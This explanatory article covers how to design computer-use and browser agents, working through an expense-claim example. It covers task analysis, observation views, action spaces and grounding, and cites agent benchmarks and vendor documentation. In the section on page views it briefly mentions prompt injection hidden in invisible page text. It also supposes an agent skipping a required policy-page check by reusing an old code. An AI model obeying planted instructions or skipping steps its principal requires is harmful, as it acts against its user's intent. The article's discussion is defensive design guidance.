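# Defining an AI agent's tools, limits and tests by the steps a human user would take

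## What it means to give an agent a human user's view and actions

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its screen, mouse and keyboard, much as an office worker does. A browser agent does the same, but only inside a web browser. Whoever sets up an agent has to decide what it can see, which actions it can take, what it may do without asking, and how to tell whether it did the job. One way to make these decisions is to list the steps a person would take to complete the task and base each decision on that list.

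To claim back a $48.20 taxi fare, an employee might find the receipt in email, look up the account code on a policy page, fill in a web form, attach the receipt and submit the form. Each step is easy, but the employee has to use three pieces of software and copy two facts from one place to another, and the submission may be awkward to undo.

### The loop

An agent does this job in a loop. It receives an observation, such as a screenshot or an accessibility tree (a text description of the buttons, fields and labels on a screen, produced for screen readers), and chooses an action. The harness, which is the software around the model, carries out the action. The program on the screen changes, and the agent receives a new observation. Each round is called a step, and the recorded sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory.

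The notation varies a little between papers. A version close to that of Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, a set of test websites for agents, is:

aₜ ~ π( · | i, o₀, a₀, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ )

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

oₜ₊₁ = Ω(sₜ₊₁)

Here i is the instruction, sₜ is the full state of the computer at step t, oₜ is the observation and aₜ is the action. Given the instruction and everything so far, the policy π assigns a probability to each possible next action, and the agent draws its action from those probabilities. T represents how the software responds, and Ω picks out the part of the new state that the agent sees.

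The part of the state that an agent observes can be small. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* that a screenshot shows the window in front, while the state includes every running process. The history inside π matters for the same reason. Once the claim form fills the screen, the receipt is no longer visible, so an agent that chose its action from the current screen alone would not know the fare.

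The transition function T, which gives the state that follows each action, is more predictable in a test environment than in an office. WebArena's sites respond the same way every time because Zhou and colleagues host them. On a live system, a session can expire or an email can arrive between two screenshots, but Sager and colleagues found that most research assumes the screen doesn't change between actions.

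The loop also needs a way to end. In Xie, Zhang and colleagues' *OSWorld* (2024), a set of desktop tasks, the agent issues DONE when it judges the task finished and FAIL when it judges the task impossible. If it issues neither, the harness stops it after a set number of steps, 15 in their experiments.

### Four families of action

An agent's action space is the set of all actions it can issue. The smallest unit in it, such as one click or one typed string, is a primitive action. Sorting actions by purpose helps in planning a task.

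| Family | What it does | In the taxi claim |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Operates a control on the screen | Press "Attach", choose the receipt file, press "Submit" |
| Type | Enters text | Put 48.20 and the account code into the form |
| Navigate | Changes which page, tab or window is in front | Go from the mailbox to the policy page, then to the form |
| Retrieve | Brings information to the agent without being meant to change anything | Search for the receipt, read the fare, look up the code, download the file |

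To search a mailbox, a person clicks in a box, types a word and presses Enter. A designer can have the agent carry out those same steps or give it a single search command. WebArena takes the first approach. Its actions cover page elements, tabs and web addresses, and the agent reads whatever page it has reached. Other systems convert pages to static text before the model gets them. *BrowserAgent* (2025) contrasts this practice with human browsing, in which people scroll, click and type to find what they need.

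"Without being meant to change anything" also describes intent, and a step that fits the phrase can still change something. Opening an email usually marks it as read, and a download saves a file.

In every family, the agent has to turn an intention such as "press Submit" into something the computer can execute, a step called grounding. The agent may have to produce screen coordinates, or it may be able to name the element. In WebArena, for example, each element has a number, and the agent clicks "Add to Cart" by giving the number beside it.

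### The same claim without the screen

Clicks and keystrokes go through the graphical user interface (GUI), the screen made for people. Two other ways into software are the command-line interface (CLI), which takes typed commands, and the application programming interface (API), which takes structured calls from other programs. If the expense system has an API, the whole form might shrink to one call:

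create_claim(amount, account_code, receipt)

*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (2025) illustrates the same contrast with a request to schedule a one-hour meeting in Google Calendar, carried out once with an API call and once through the calendar's screens. *WALT* (2025) provides similar calls for websites, so an agent can call search(query) or create(listing) instead of making a series of clicks.

Even with an API call, something still has to find the fare and the account code before it can fill in the arguments, and the mailbox and the policy page may have no API that the employee is allowed to use. Staying on the screen may now reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026), the same model scored within four points whether it used the screen or API calls.

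### Three reasons for the practice, and what each assumes

The main reason developers give for this approach is that it lets an agent work with more software. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (2024), a survey, describes the GUI as a universal control interface, since the same few basic actions work in any application. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) cites the "long tail" of digital tasks for which nobody has built an agent-friendly API. Filling in an expense form written years ago for one company is an example of such a task.

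This assumes that the agent can see and do everything the software requires of a person, and that the software doesn't block automated use. Xie and colleagues noted that earlier web action spaces had no right-click or Ctrl-click, which makes some tasks impossible however good the model is. If the claim form shows "attachment too large" for only two seconds, an agent that works from occasional screenshots may miss the message and submit a claim with no receipt. Zhou and colleagues hosted their own sites partly because live ones use CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out.

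The practice also makes an agent's work easier for people to follow. Anyone who has filled in an expense form can watch a recording of an agent filling one in and spot a wrong account code. API calls happen out of the user's sight, and the 2024 survey describes API agents as harder for end users to debug. Several of OpenAI's safeguards relied on this visibility. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), its browser agent asked for approval before significant actions such as submitting an order, and it required the user to supervise closely on sensitive sites such as email.

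This assumes that someone reviews the record and that it is short enough to review. A person can read forty screenshots of one taxi claim, but forty for each of several hundred claims are too many. A trajectory also shows what the agent did but not why, so a reviewer can see that it typed a certain code but not whether it found the code on the policy page or guessed.

Giving an agent a human user's view and actions also lets a tester compare it with a person. If both face the same screen with the same mouse and keyboard, the tester can give them the same tasks and use the person's result as the human baseline. Of the three reasons, comparison is probably the most attractive to a researcher and the easiest to get wrong, because the test conditions have to match as well as the screen. When Anthropic tested its first computer-use model on OSWorld, the model completed 14.9% of tasks, and 22.0%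 when it was allowed more steps. The higher step limit alone raised the score by nearly half, and a person doing the same tasks would rarely have a step limit.

### From World of Bits to Operator

The idea is older than the language models that made it practical. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) built a platform on which agents completed web tasks with low-level keyboard and mouse actions. Crowdworkers wrote the tasks as questions and then demonstrated the answers on real websites. The researchers stored the web traffic so that the sites could be replayed offline, and trained agents both to imitate the demonstrations and to learn through trial and reward. The agents completed a range of the tasks, but the researchers concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large". Casey Chu, who worked on OpenAI's later ChatGPT agent, said the codename for its computer-use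 part was "World of Bits 2", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3, a language model, a text-only browser with a short list of commands based on the steps a person would take: search, follow a link, find text in the page, scroll, go back, and quote a passage for later use as a reference. People used a friendlier graphical version that showed essentially the same information and allowed the same actions. The researchers designed it this way so that people could do the same task as the model. This let them collect about 6,000 demonstrations for the model to imitate, and then compare its answers with those of the demonstrators. Human judges preferred the best model's answer to the demonstrator's 56% of the time.

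The next test environments contained working software. For WebArena, Zhou and colleagues went through about 200 examples from their own browser histories to see what people do online, then built a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, with 812 tasks. The best agent they tried, based on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people. OSWorld covered a whole desktop, with 369 tasks in spreadsheets, mail, image editing and other programs, and gave agents the full range of mouse and keyboard actions. People completed about 72% of the tasks and the best agent about 12%. All these scores are out of date and don't show what current agents can do.

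Products followed within months. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing computer use* (2024) announced a public beta of computer use for developers. One example, similar to the taxi claim, was a request to fill out a form with data from the user's computer and the web, which the model would carry out by checking a spreadsheet, opening a browser, finding the pages and entering the data. In a companion post, *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic explained that developers had until then built special tools to suit the model, and could now "make the model fit the tools". Much of the training consisted of teaching the model to count pixels so that it could place the cursor correctly. The model practised on simple software such as a calculator and a text editor, and it learned to use other programs faster than the researchers had expected.

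OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025. It worked from screenshots in its own browser, and its underlying model scored 38.1% on OSWorld and 58.1% on WebArena. OpenAI also published a few informal trials, including one directly relevant to writing down steps. When asked to find a London concert hall on a booking site, the model succeeded in 3 out of 10 attempts. When the prompt gave the exact hours and a hint to look in the filters section, it succeeded in 8. Ten attempts are very few, and the prompt changed in two ways at once, but the improvement is what one would expect. OpenAI integrated Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

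### What a human-style interface leaves open

A human-style interface determines how an agent acts, but not how it thinks, how fast it works or which route it takes. People watching a cursor move across a screen can easily assume that the agent is like a human in these ways too.

An agent reasons before it acts through the interface. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) adds a term to the loop for the model's reasoning between an observation and an action. That reasoning can be a sentence or a long search through possible plans, and the resulting click looks the same. For example, WebGPT's browser was much like the one the demonstrators used, but the best model drafted 64 answers to each question, and a second model, trained on human preferences, picked one. The 56% figure therefore compares the best of 64 attempts with a single human answer.

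An agent limited to a human user's actions can still work faster than a human. In OSWorld, the agent issues its mouse and keyboard actions as lines of Python, which Xie and colleagues allow it to put inside a loop. A single "action" can therefore be several hundred keystrokes, entered faster than any person could type them.

An agent with a keyboard can take routes other than the form on the screen. One of the sample actions in the OSWorld paper is Ctrl+Alt+T, which opens a terminal on a standard Ubuntu desktop. From there, an agent restricted to human input can use the whole command line. In the taxi claim, the employer may want every claimant to go through the policy page because a person would notice a new rule about taxis there. But an agent with exactly the employee's screen, mouse and keyboard can copy the account code from last month's claim and never open the page.

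## Writing a task down as the steps a person would take

"Claim back my taxi fare" is clear to a colleague who has done it before, but a new colleague would have to ask which system to use, which receipt to attach and what to check before submitting. *Work2Skill* (2026), a study of how to turn recordings of people at work into instructions for agents, makes the same point with the request "submit my reimbursement". An agent is in the new colleague's position but may guess instead of asking, so a written list of steps gives it the answers in advance.

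### From the end result to single actions

Most of the procedure comes from hierarchical task analysis, which Annett and Duncan developed in the 1960s for training people to run steel and petrochemical plants. Older methods broke a job down into physical movements, which explained little about work that consisted mainly of monitoring machinery and making decisions. As Annett explains in *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (2003), the analyst starts from the goal instead, because people can reach the same goal by different routes. Adapted to an agent, the procedure is:

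1. State the end result as something another person could check.
2. Split it into subgoals that don't overlap and that together cover the whole job.
3. Split each subgoal into steps, and each step into primitive actions.
4. For each step, note what the person must know, where they find it, what the step changes, and how they would see that it worked.
5. Write down the plan, meaning the order of the steps and the conditions for doing them.

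The end result of the taxi claim is one submitted claim for $48.20 in the expense system, under the right account code and with the receipt attached. "Fill in the form" would be a poor statement of the goal, because an employee could fill it in perfectly and forget to submit it.

Annett's notes for each step cover its goal, what triggers it, the action, and the feedback that shows success. The adapted version adds where each fact is, so the designer knows what the agent must be able to see, and what the step changes, so the designer knows what permission the agent needs. According to Annett, analysts too often ignore the feedback, perhaps because they assume that any action they can name will succeed. The step "Press Submit" is incomplete, for example, because an employee knows that the claim went through only when a claim number appears.

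| Step | Primitive actions | What the person must know, and where it is | What changes | How they see that it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Get the receipt** | | | | |
| 1.1 Find the email | Click the search box, type "taxi", press Enter | Rough date of the ride: memory or calendar | Nothing | An email with the right date appears |
| 1.2 Read the total | Click the email, scroll | Which figure is the amount paid: receipt | The email loses its unread mark | The total, $48.20, is visible |
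| 1.3 Save the receipt | Click "Download" | Where files go: browser settings | A new file on the computer | The file opens and shows the same receipt |
| **2. Find the account code** | | | | |
| 2.1 Open the policy page | Load the page | Its address: staff website | Nothing | The page is the current version |
| 2.2 Read the rule on taxis | Scroll | Purpose of the trip: calendar or memory | Nothing | Exactly one code fits the trip |
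| **3. Fill in the form** | | | | |
| 3.1 Start a claim | Load the form, click "New claim" | Whether this ride is already on a claim: list of past claims | The system may create a draft | An empty form opens |
| 3.2 Enter the date and amount | Click each field, type | Date and total: receipt | The draft | The form shows the right date and 48.20 |
| 3.3 Enter the account code | Click the field, type | The code: policy page | The draft | The account's name appears beside the code |
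| 3.4 Attach the receipt | Click "Attach", choose the file | File name: downloads folder | The system stores a copy | The file name appears on the form |
| **4. Check and submit** | | | | |
| 4.1 Compare the form with its sources | Switch windows, scroll | Date, total and code: receipt and policy page | Nothing | All three match |
| 4.2 Look for new email | Switch to the mailbox | What has arrived since step 1.2: inbox | Nothing, unless they open a message | No new message affects the claim |
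| 4.3 If the evidence conflicts, ask | Write and send a message | Who can settle it: policy page | A message goes out and the claim waits | An answer arrives |
| 4.4 Submit | Click "Submit" | That nothing from 4.1 to 4.3 is still open | The claim goes to an approver | A claim number appears |

The plan is to do steps 1 and 2 in either order, then 3, then 4. Step 4.3 applies only if something conflicts, and the employee repeats 4.1 after getting an answer. These are human steps, so an agent may need several rounds of observing and acting to complete one row.

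### The steps people leave out

Most people asked how to claim a taxi fare would probably describe rows 1.1 to 3.4 and then say "submit it". They would leave out rows 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3, although many of them compare the total with the receipt every time without thinking of it as a step.

These omissions matter because agents have trouble with the same things. XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a successor to OSWorld with much longer tasks, includes a reimbursement claim that resembles the taxi claim but has more complications. The receipts are messy, a new email changes the task halfway through, and the agent has to ask the user about an inconsistency and review the claim before submitting it. Across all the tasks, the agents were good at individual actions on the screen but failed because they missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped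 verification.

The new email is hard to place in a list of steps because a person watches for it while filling in the form, glancing at a notification in the corner of the screen when it appears. Annett calls this a time-sharing plan, in which someone pursues two goals at once. An agent that acts on one screenshot at a time can't watch the mailbox while the form fills the screen, so the designer has to replace the watching with a check at a fixed point. The best place is just before "Submit", the last point at which the claim can still be changed easily in response to the email.

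"Ask if the evidence conflicts" also needs more detail. If the receipt shows $48.20 and the card statement shows $53.20 because the employee added a $5 tip, an agent told only to enter the amount has to choose between them. The table should identify which documents have to agree, who can settle a difference, and what happens to the half-finished claim in the meantime.

### How fine the steps should be

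Any step can be split further, down to the movement of a finger. Annett and Duncan's rule is to stop splitting a step when p × c is acceptably low, where p is the probability of getting the step wrong and c is how serious the consequences would be.

Some invented figures show how this works. If an employee opens the wrong email one time in ten and loses ten seconds, the expected loss is one second per claim, and row 1.1 needs no more detail. If they pick the wrong account code one time in fifty, and the accounts department spends half an hour correcting it, the expected loss is 36 seconds per claim. Row 2.2 is then worth splitting into reading the purpose of the trip, comparing it with each rule on the page, and copying the code that fits. Real figures are seldom available, and Annett accepts estimates.

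The probability of an error depends on who is doing the work. Annett says that complete novices need much more detail than experienced operators. An agent makes different errors from both, since it may type 48.20 correctly every time and still misread a creased receipt. It makes sense to write the first version with a person's errors in mind, then split the steps again after watching the agent fail.

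A more detailed list of steps isn't always better. The most detailed list is a raw recording of clicks and keystrokes, but a click at a certain pixel means nothing once the layout changes. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, merged an average of 5,831 such events per person into 981 actions before analysing them. Xiao, An and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-SOP*, compared raw recordings with described steps, using software for designing solar power plants. One model passed one of five tasks with no procedure, two with an expert's raw recording, and all five when another stage had first turned each recorded event into a described step, such as typing the project name into the project-name field. The test was small, and the researchers counted the best of three attempts.

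The rows of the table have about the right level of detail for most purposes. They describe what a person is trying to do, so they remain true if the buttons on the form move or the designer later replaces the form with an API call. The primitive actions have their own column because they are the most likely to change.

The method takes practice. Annett describes a study in which students with some training analysed how to make a cup of tea or paint a door. They did poorly, especially at building the hierarchy, and more training helped but did not fix all the problems. Someone who does the job regularly should check the table before anyone uses it.

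### Putting times on the steps

Primitive actions are useful for estimating how long a person would take. Card, Moran and Newell (1980), in *The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems*, proposed adding up standard times for a handful of basic operations, which they called operators. Their chapter *The Keystroke-Level Model*, in a 1983 book, gives these values:

- M, preparing mentally for the next action: 1.35 seconds
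- P, pointing at something with the mouse: 1.10 seconds, without the click
- K, pressing a key or mouse button: 0.20 seconds for an average skilled typist
- H, moving a hand between mouse and keyboard: 0.40 seconds

The model also has an operator for drawing lines and one for waiting while the system responds. Neither is needed for typing the fare into the amount field, if the form responds at once. The employee thinks, points at the field, clicks, moves a hand to the keyboard and types the five characters of "48.20":

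M + P + K + H + 5K = 1.35 + 1.10 + 0.20 + 0.40 + (5 × 0.20) = 4.05 seconds

More recent measurements are close to the original physical times. Burns, Ritter and Zhang (2016), in *Using Naturalistic Typing to Update Architecture Typing Constants*, logged 45 people using their own computers and found an average of 0.195 seconds per keystroke and 0.32 seconds to move from mouse to keyboard. With those values, the entry takes about 3.95 seconds.

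In *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, Kieras (1993) says the hardest part of using the model is deciding how many mental steps (Ms) to include and where to put them. He recommends 1.2 seconds for each M and 0.28 seconds per keystroke for ordinary users, so the same entry takes 4.3 seconds with one M. But he also suggests an M each for recalling a value, finding something on the screen and checking an entry. Someone who does all three takes 6.7 seconds, so the estimate depends much more on how careful the person is than on how fast they type.

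The model covers only an expert who knows the method and makes no mistakes. It leaves out the time spent working out what to do next, which Card and colleagues put at 2 to 3 seconds for people following a marked-up page and 5 to 30 seconds for people generating their own tasks in routine design work. Within those limits it can be fairly accurate. In one circuit design session, it predicted that carrying out the commands would take 1,192 seconds, and the user took 1,028.

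For the taxi claim, the model estimates row 3.2 reasonably well but row 2.2 poorly, because in row 2.2 the employee reads a policy and decides which rule applies. Adding up the whole table this way would underestimate how long a real employee takes. The total also wouldn't apply to an agent, which can enter a long string as quickly as a short one.

### Where the list comes from

An analyst can get the steps by interviewing someone who does the job, reading the official procedure, trying the task, or recording someone at work.

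Annett thinks interviews are often the best way to begin, particularly if the questions are about goals and failures. Watching a routine day may reveal little about rare but important events. But in interviews, experts can't report what they do unconsciously. In one case Annett observed, skilled operators weren't clear about which cues they used for an important decision. An experiment that blocked sources of information one at a time showed that they relied on the sound of the machinery, although the obvious cue was the look of the product.

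Written procedures contain official rules that an interview may miss, but they are written for readers who know the workplace. For example, an expense policy might tell staff to "use the travel code" when the form offers two travel codes. To measure the difficulty of the procedures in *SOP-Bench* (2025), a test of agents on industrial procedures, three experts rated each one from 1 to 10 on factors including ambiguity and implicit knowledge.

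Trying the task oneself takes little effort and shows every screen. A newcomer may notice steps that an expert would omit. In Kieras's analysis of dragging a file to the trash, a new user stops to think or check seven times and an experienced user twice. But one attempt with a tidy receipt won't reveal the unusual cases or anything that only insiders know. For OSWORLD 2.0, the developers drafted most of the tasks after learning the software themselves, and a second person checked each draft.

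Recording has attracted the most research, because a model can write the first draft of the steps. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer tools that turn a recorded demonstration into something an agent can reuse. For *WONDERBREAD*, Wornow, Narayan and colleagues (2024) collected 2,928 demonstrations of 598 web tasks, each with a video, a log of actions and a written guide, and asked models to write the guide from the video and log. GPT-4 recovered 88% of the steps in the human-written guides, and 80% of the steps it wrote were in them. Many of the extra steps were plausible but invented, such as going to a page where the demonstration had already started. The models were much worse at judging whether a person had followed a given list of steps exactly, with a best F1 score of 0.27, where 1 is perfect. Current models are far stronger, but a reviewer can still easily miss an invented step that looks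 reasonable.

Agents benefit from lists of the steps a person would take. Work2Skill recorded 350 demonstrations and used models to turn them into written procedures. On 64 office and everyday tasks, GPT-5.5 earned full credit on 23% without a procedure and 48% with one. The procedures came from demonstrations of those same tasks, which inflates the result. When details such as dates and destinations changed, the gain was only about nine percentage points (37.5% to 46.9%).

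Expert-written steps worked better than model-written ones in the one direct comparison here. *LegacyWorld* (Reintjes, Chand and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 28 Windows tasks, many of them in dental, clinical and administrative software. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 78.6% of the tasks correctly with steps written by experts, and 50.0% with steps that another model had written from a single screen recording. In most of the additional failures, the agent stopped without leaving unwanted changes.

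The comparison probably makes recording look worse than it has to be. Reintjes and colleagues' videos highlighted mouse clicks but had no keystroke log, so shortcuts and quick actions could be hard to see or missing. In Work2Skill, removing the key log and the marks added to the screenshots cut GPT-5.5's full-credit rate from 48% to about 27%, almost as low as with no procedure. A recording of the taxi claim should therefore include keystrokes and button names as well as video.

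Even a perfect recording, like an agent's trajectory, lacks the reasons for each action and doesn't show which values will differ next time. Xiao and colleagues therefore have a person add the rules of the trade and mark the values that vary. Similarly, in *UI-Mate* (2026), a model describes the recorded actions and groups them into named subtasks, and the user then corrects this draft. The system stores the corrections separately so that the model can't overwrite them. For most teams, the best approach is probably to record someone who does the job, let a model write the draft, and then interview that person about it.

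### Several routes, and steps that depend on what turns up

Wornow and colleagues had at least four people demonstrate each task, because people in the same workplace do the same job differently. For example, one employee might search their mailbox for a taxi receipt, while another downloads it from the taxi firm's app. Including every method would make the list of steps unusable, but including only one makes that method look compulsory.

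A practical solution is to write one route and mark the binding steps. A step is binding if the employer would object to the same claim arriving without it. Nobody minds how the employee found the email in row 1.1, but the employer might well mind if the employee skipped row 2.1, since the rule on taxis may have changed. Reintjes and colleagues similarly separate the procedure from a task contract, which sets out the starting state, the goal state, and the changes the agent may and may not make. They could therefore replace the experts' steps with the model's without changing the definition of a correct result.

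Other steps depend on what the person finds. An average is enough for estimating time. For one text editor, Card and colleagues assumed that users scrolled 0.4 times per selection, and counted 0.4 of the time a scroll takes. An agent, however, needs the condition itself. In Annett's example of a supermarket checkout, how the cashier enters a price depends on whether the goods are loose, whether the bar code is missing, and whether it fails to scan. The matching rule for the taxi claim might be that if the receipt and the card statement agree, the agent enters the total, and if they differ by a tip, it follows the policy on tips.

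Conditions can also set the order of the work. In one Work2Skill test, the agent had to book a restaurant and deal with three fallback restaurants before confirming. The Work2Skill procedure placed the confirmation after the fallbacks and included a recheck of fields that might have reset along the way. GPT-5.5 met all eight requirements with this procedure. With instructions that two other methods had drawn from the same demonstration, it made the main booking but left much of the rest undone, and scored 55 out of 100.

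Five independent yes-or-no conditions produce 32 possible paths, and nobody will write them all down, so the list needs a default for everything its author didn't foresee. Reintjes and colleagues' harness gives the agent an explicit way to stop when the screen isn't what it expected. In the taxi claim, the default could be to save the draft without submitting it and tell the employee what didn't match.

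## Choosing what the agent sees and which actions it has

The step table lists the facts and actions a task requires, and the designer has to turn them into a view and a set of tools for the agent. An employee reads the fare off the receipt, but the designer has to decide whether the agent gets a picture of the receipt, its text, or a description of the page around it. If the designer chooses wrong, even a very capable agent can't find the $48.20 fare.

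### Four ways to show a page

The table below compares the usual options and how many tokens each uses. Tokens are the small units of text or image that a model processes and that developers pay for. The figures come from *Computer use tool* and *Browser use tool*, Anthropic's current documentation for desktop and browser agents.

| View | What it shows | What it hides | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
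| Screenshot | Layout, pictures, colours, anything drawn on the screen | Whatever is out of view, and small print if the harness shrinks the image | About 1,000 to 1,800 tokens |
| Accessibility tree | The names and types of buttons, fields and links | Pictures without descriptions, and controls that the page draws for itself | Often less than a screenshot, but much more on a long page |
| Page source | All the code and text behind the page, including hidden parts | How the page looks | Usually the most, because layout code comes with the text |
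| Extracted text | The words on the page | Buttons, layout, which option someone has selected | Usually the least |

The best view for the taxi claim changes from step to step. The policy page is mostly prose, so extracted text is probably enough. The claim form consists of labelled fields, which the tree describes well. The receipt may be a photograph, in which case only an image will show the total. Anthropic recommends reading the tree first and taking a screenshot only when layout or images matter.

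The tree usually takes fewer tokens than a screenshot, but on a long page it can take more. Anthropic tells developers to cut off the tree at 50,000 characters. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 12,500 tokens, as many as seven to twelve screenshots take. The agent can avoid most of these tokens by asking only for elements it can click or type in, or for one part of the page.

How complete the tree is also depends on how the page is built. Some programs draw their interface on a canvas, an area that the software paints like a picture, and the tree may then contain nothing for the buttons a person can see. Anthropic warns of the same problem with embedded video, remote desktops and some frames that load content from other sites.

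Agents can have several views at once. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes BrowserGym, a common environment in which researchers can run different web agents on different sets of tasks. According to *WorkArena* (2024), a test of office-type web tasks, BrowserGym supplies the chat with the user, the addresses of open pages, the page source, the accessibility tree and any error from the last action. Designers can easily forget to include the error. A person notices when a button does nothing, but an agent that sees nearly identical screenshots before and after a click may assume that the click worked.

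### Where these views differ from a person's

Screenshots don't capture motion or sound. An agent that relies on them misses brief messages, and it can't tell from a single image of a spinning icon whether a form is still loading or has hung.

Page source has the opposite problem, since it can include text that no user sees, such as a menu that hasn't opened or a sentence in white letters on a white background. A hidden list of account codes could save the agent several clicks, but the agent may choose a code that the form no longer offers to employees. Hidden text is also a convenient place for prompt injection, meaning instructions that someone has planted for the agent to follow. The accessibility tree can also include elements outside the visible part of the page. For example, one setting in Anthropic's tool returns elements that a person would have to scroll to reach.

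Memory is a less obvious difference. An employee who forgets the fare can glance at the receipt again, but the model sees an earlier screenshot only if the harness sends it again. Suppose the taxi claim takes 40 steps, with one new screenshot per step, and the harness resends all the earlier ones each time. The model then processes

1 + 2 + … + 40 = (40 × 41) / 2 = 820 screenshots

or between 820,000 and about 1.5 million tokens, for only 40 different pictures. Caching, in which the provider stores the unchanged beginning of a request, makes the repeated images cheaper but doesn't remove them.

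Many developers therefore drop old screenshots. Anthropic suggests keeping the last three and clearing the rest every 25 turns, because removing one every turn would make the cache useless. But for its newest models, it advises against removing any, because doing so invalidates the reasoning the model produced after the removed screenshot. It recommends shrinking the images instead and condensing the history when it gets too long.

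Whichever method the designer uses, it is sensible to have the agent write down each fact and its source when it finds it, such as "48.20, total on the receipt". Text takes up very little room, and the agent can compare the form with it in row 4.1.

### Which human user?

So far "a human user" has meant a sighted person with a mouse. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing the same 60 tasks on Windows. The sighted participants averaged about 52 mouse actions and 21 key presses per task. The blind and low-vision participants averaged 179 key presses and didn't use the mouse, excluding one person who used a magnifier as well as a screen reader. The blind and low-vision group completed about 85% of the tasks and took 211 seconds on average, while the sighted group completed 99% and took 92 seconds.

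The researchers then restricted an agent in similar ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 78.3% of the tasks with a mouse, a keyboard and the whole screen. It completed 41.7% with only a keyboard and 28.3% with the screen magnified to 150%, even though it had up to 100 steps in these two conditions and 50 in the normal one.

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues call the keyboard-only version a screen-reader agent, but it still received full screenshots while the screen reader ran. The experiment therefore tested an agent without a mouse, not one that perceives a page as a blind person does. The magnifier result is uncertain because 28.3% of 60 tasks is 17 successes, while the written breakdown by category mentions only two. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, so a current model's performance might drop much less.

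An agent that works from the accessibility tree is in some ways closer to a screen-reader user, since both depend on the labels developers gave their buttons. But a screen-reader user goes through a page piece by piece, while the agent gets the whole tree at once.

The differences in method are at least as useful to a designer as the scores. The blind and low-vision participants waited for the screen reader to finish and often repeated an action to make sure it had worked. In all three conditions, the agent sometimes completed every intermediate step but left out the final "Save" or "Apply". If a designer interviewed a screen-reader user about the taxi claim, the resulting table would probably include more checks that the agent could use.

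The choice of person also affects who can supervise the agent. A sighted employee can watch the agent fill in the form, but Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues note that blind users get very little accessible feedback from these agents. If the person responsible for the claim uses a screen reader, the agent needs to report its steps in text.

### What current action lists contain

Developers rarely have to invent an action space, because the main model providers publish their own. The table compares Anthropic's list of desktop actions with the lists in OpenAI's and Google's current documentation and in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), which describes Alibaba's agent for phones, browsers and desktops.

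| Purpose | Anthropic, desktop (17 actions) | OpenAI (9) | Google, browser (20) | *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look | Screenshot, zoom, cursor position | Screenshot | Screenshot | None: a screenshot arrives at each step |
| Click | Left, right, middle, double, triple | Click, double-click | Left, right, middle, double, triple | Click, double-click, long press |
| Drag, hold, hover | Drag, mouse down, mouse up, move | Drag, move | Drag, mouse down, mouse up, move | Drag |
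| Type | Type text, press key, hold key | Type text, press key | Type text, press key, key down, key up, key combination | Type text |
| Move around | Scroll | Scroll | Scroll, load address, back, forward | Open app, system button |
| Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Ask or finish | None | None | None | Ask user, terminate |
| Bypass the screen | None | None | None | Run a command, call an API |

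The totals are a poor measure of what each agent can do. OpenAI's nine actions cover right-clicking because "click" has a setting for the mouse button, while Anthropic and Google count each kind of click as a separate action. Google also has a list of 17 actions for desktops, which leaves out the three browser commands, and a list of 10 for phones.

A more important difference is how far the actions in each list depart from those a person would take by hand. Google's browser list includes an action that loads an address directly, which is close to typing it in. Anthropic's browser tool, which has 27 actions by default, goes further by letting the agent search a page for "add to cart button" in ordinary language, or set the value of a form field without clicking or typing. Qwen-UI-Agent can also run commands without using the screen. Its designers had it work through the screen where that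 suits the task and use commands for jobs such as processing data, so its actions were not meant to match a person's.

Google's current models also attach a short statement of intent to every action, such as "Click the search box to type the destination." This partly fills a gap in the recordings described earlier, which show what an agent did but not why. But the model writes the statement itself, so a reviewer shouldn't treat it as proof of how the model chose the action.

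An agent can fail a task because it lacks a single action. An *Eval Analysis Summary* of browser-agent tests describes an agent that filled in every required field of a web form except the profile picture, then gave up because it had no tool for uploading a file. The taxi claim also requires a file upload, in row 3.4. Clicking "Attach" normally opens an operating-system window, which an agent confined to the web page can't see. *Available Tools*, the documentation for the browser-agent library Browser Use, lists file upload among the library's default actions. Anthropic's browser tool can also upload files, but the developer must switch that action on.

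### Coordinates and element labels

The two common ways of grounding an action, by screen position and by element label, go wrong in different ways.

Positions work on anything visible, but the agent and the harness have to agree on what the numbers mean. Anthropic's models give them in pixels of the screenshot. Google's give them on a grid from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen, and the harness converts them:

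x in pixels = (x / 1000) × screen width

y in pixels = (y / 1000) × screen height

On a screen of 1440 by 900 pixels, a click at (800, 800) therefore lands at (1152, 720).

Mistakes in this conversion can make a good model look incompetent. Anthropic's sample code shrinks large screenshots by the factor

s = min(1, 1568 / longer side, √(1,150,000 / total pixels))

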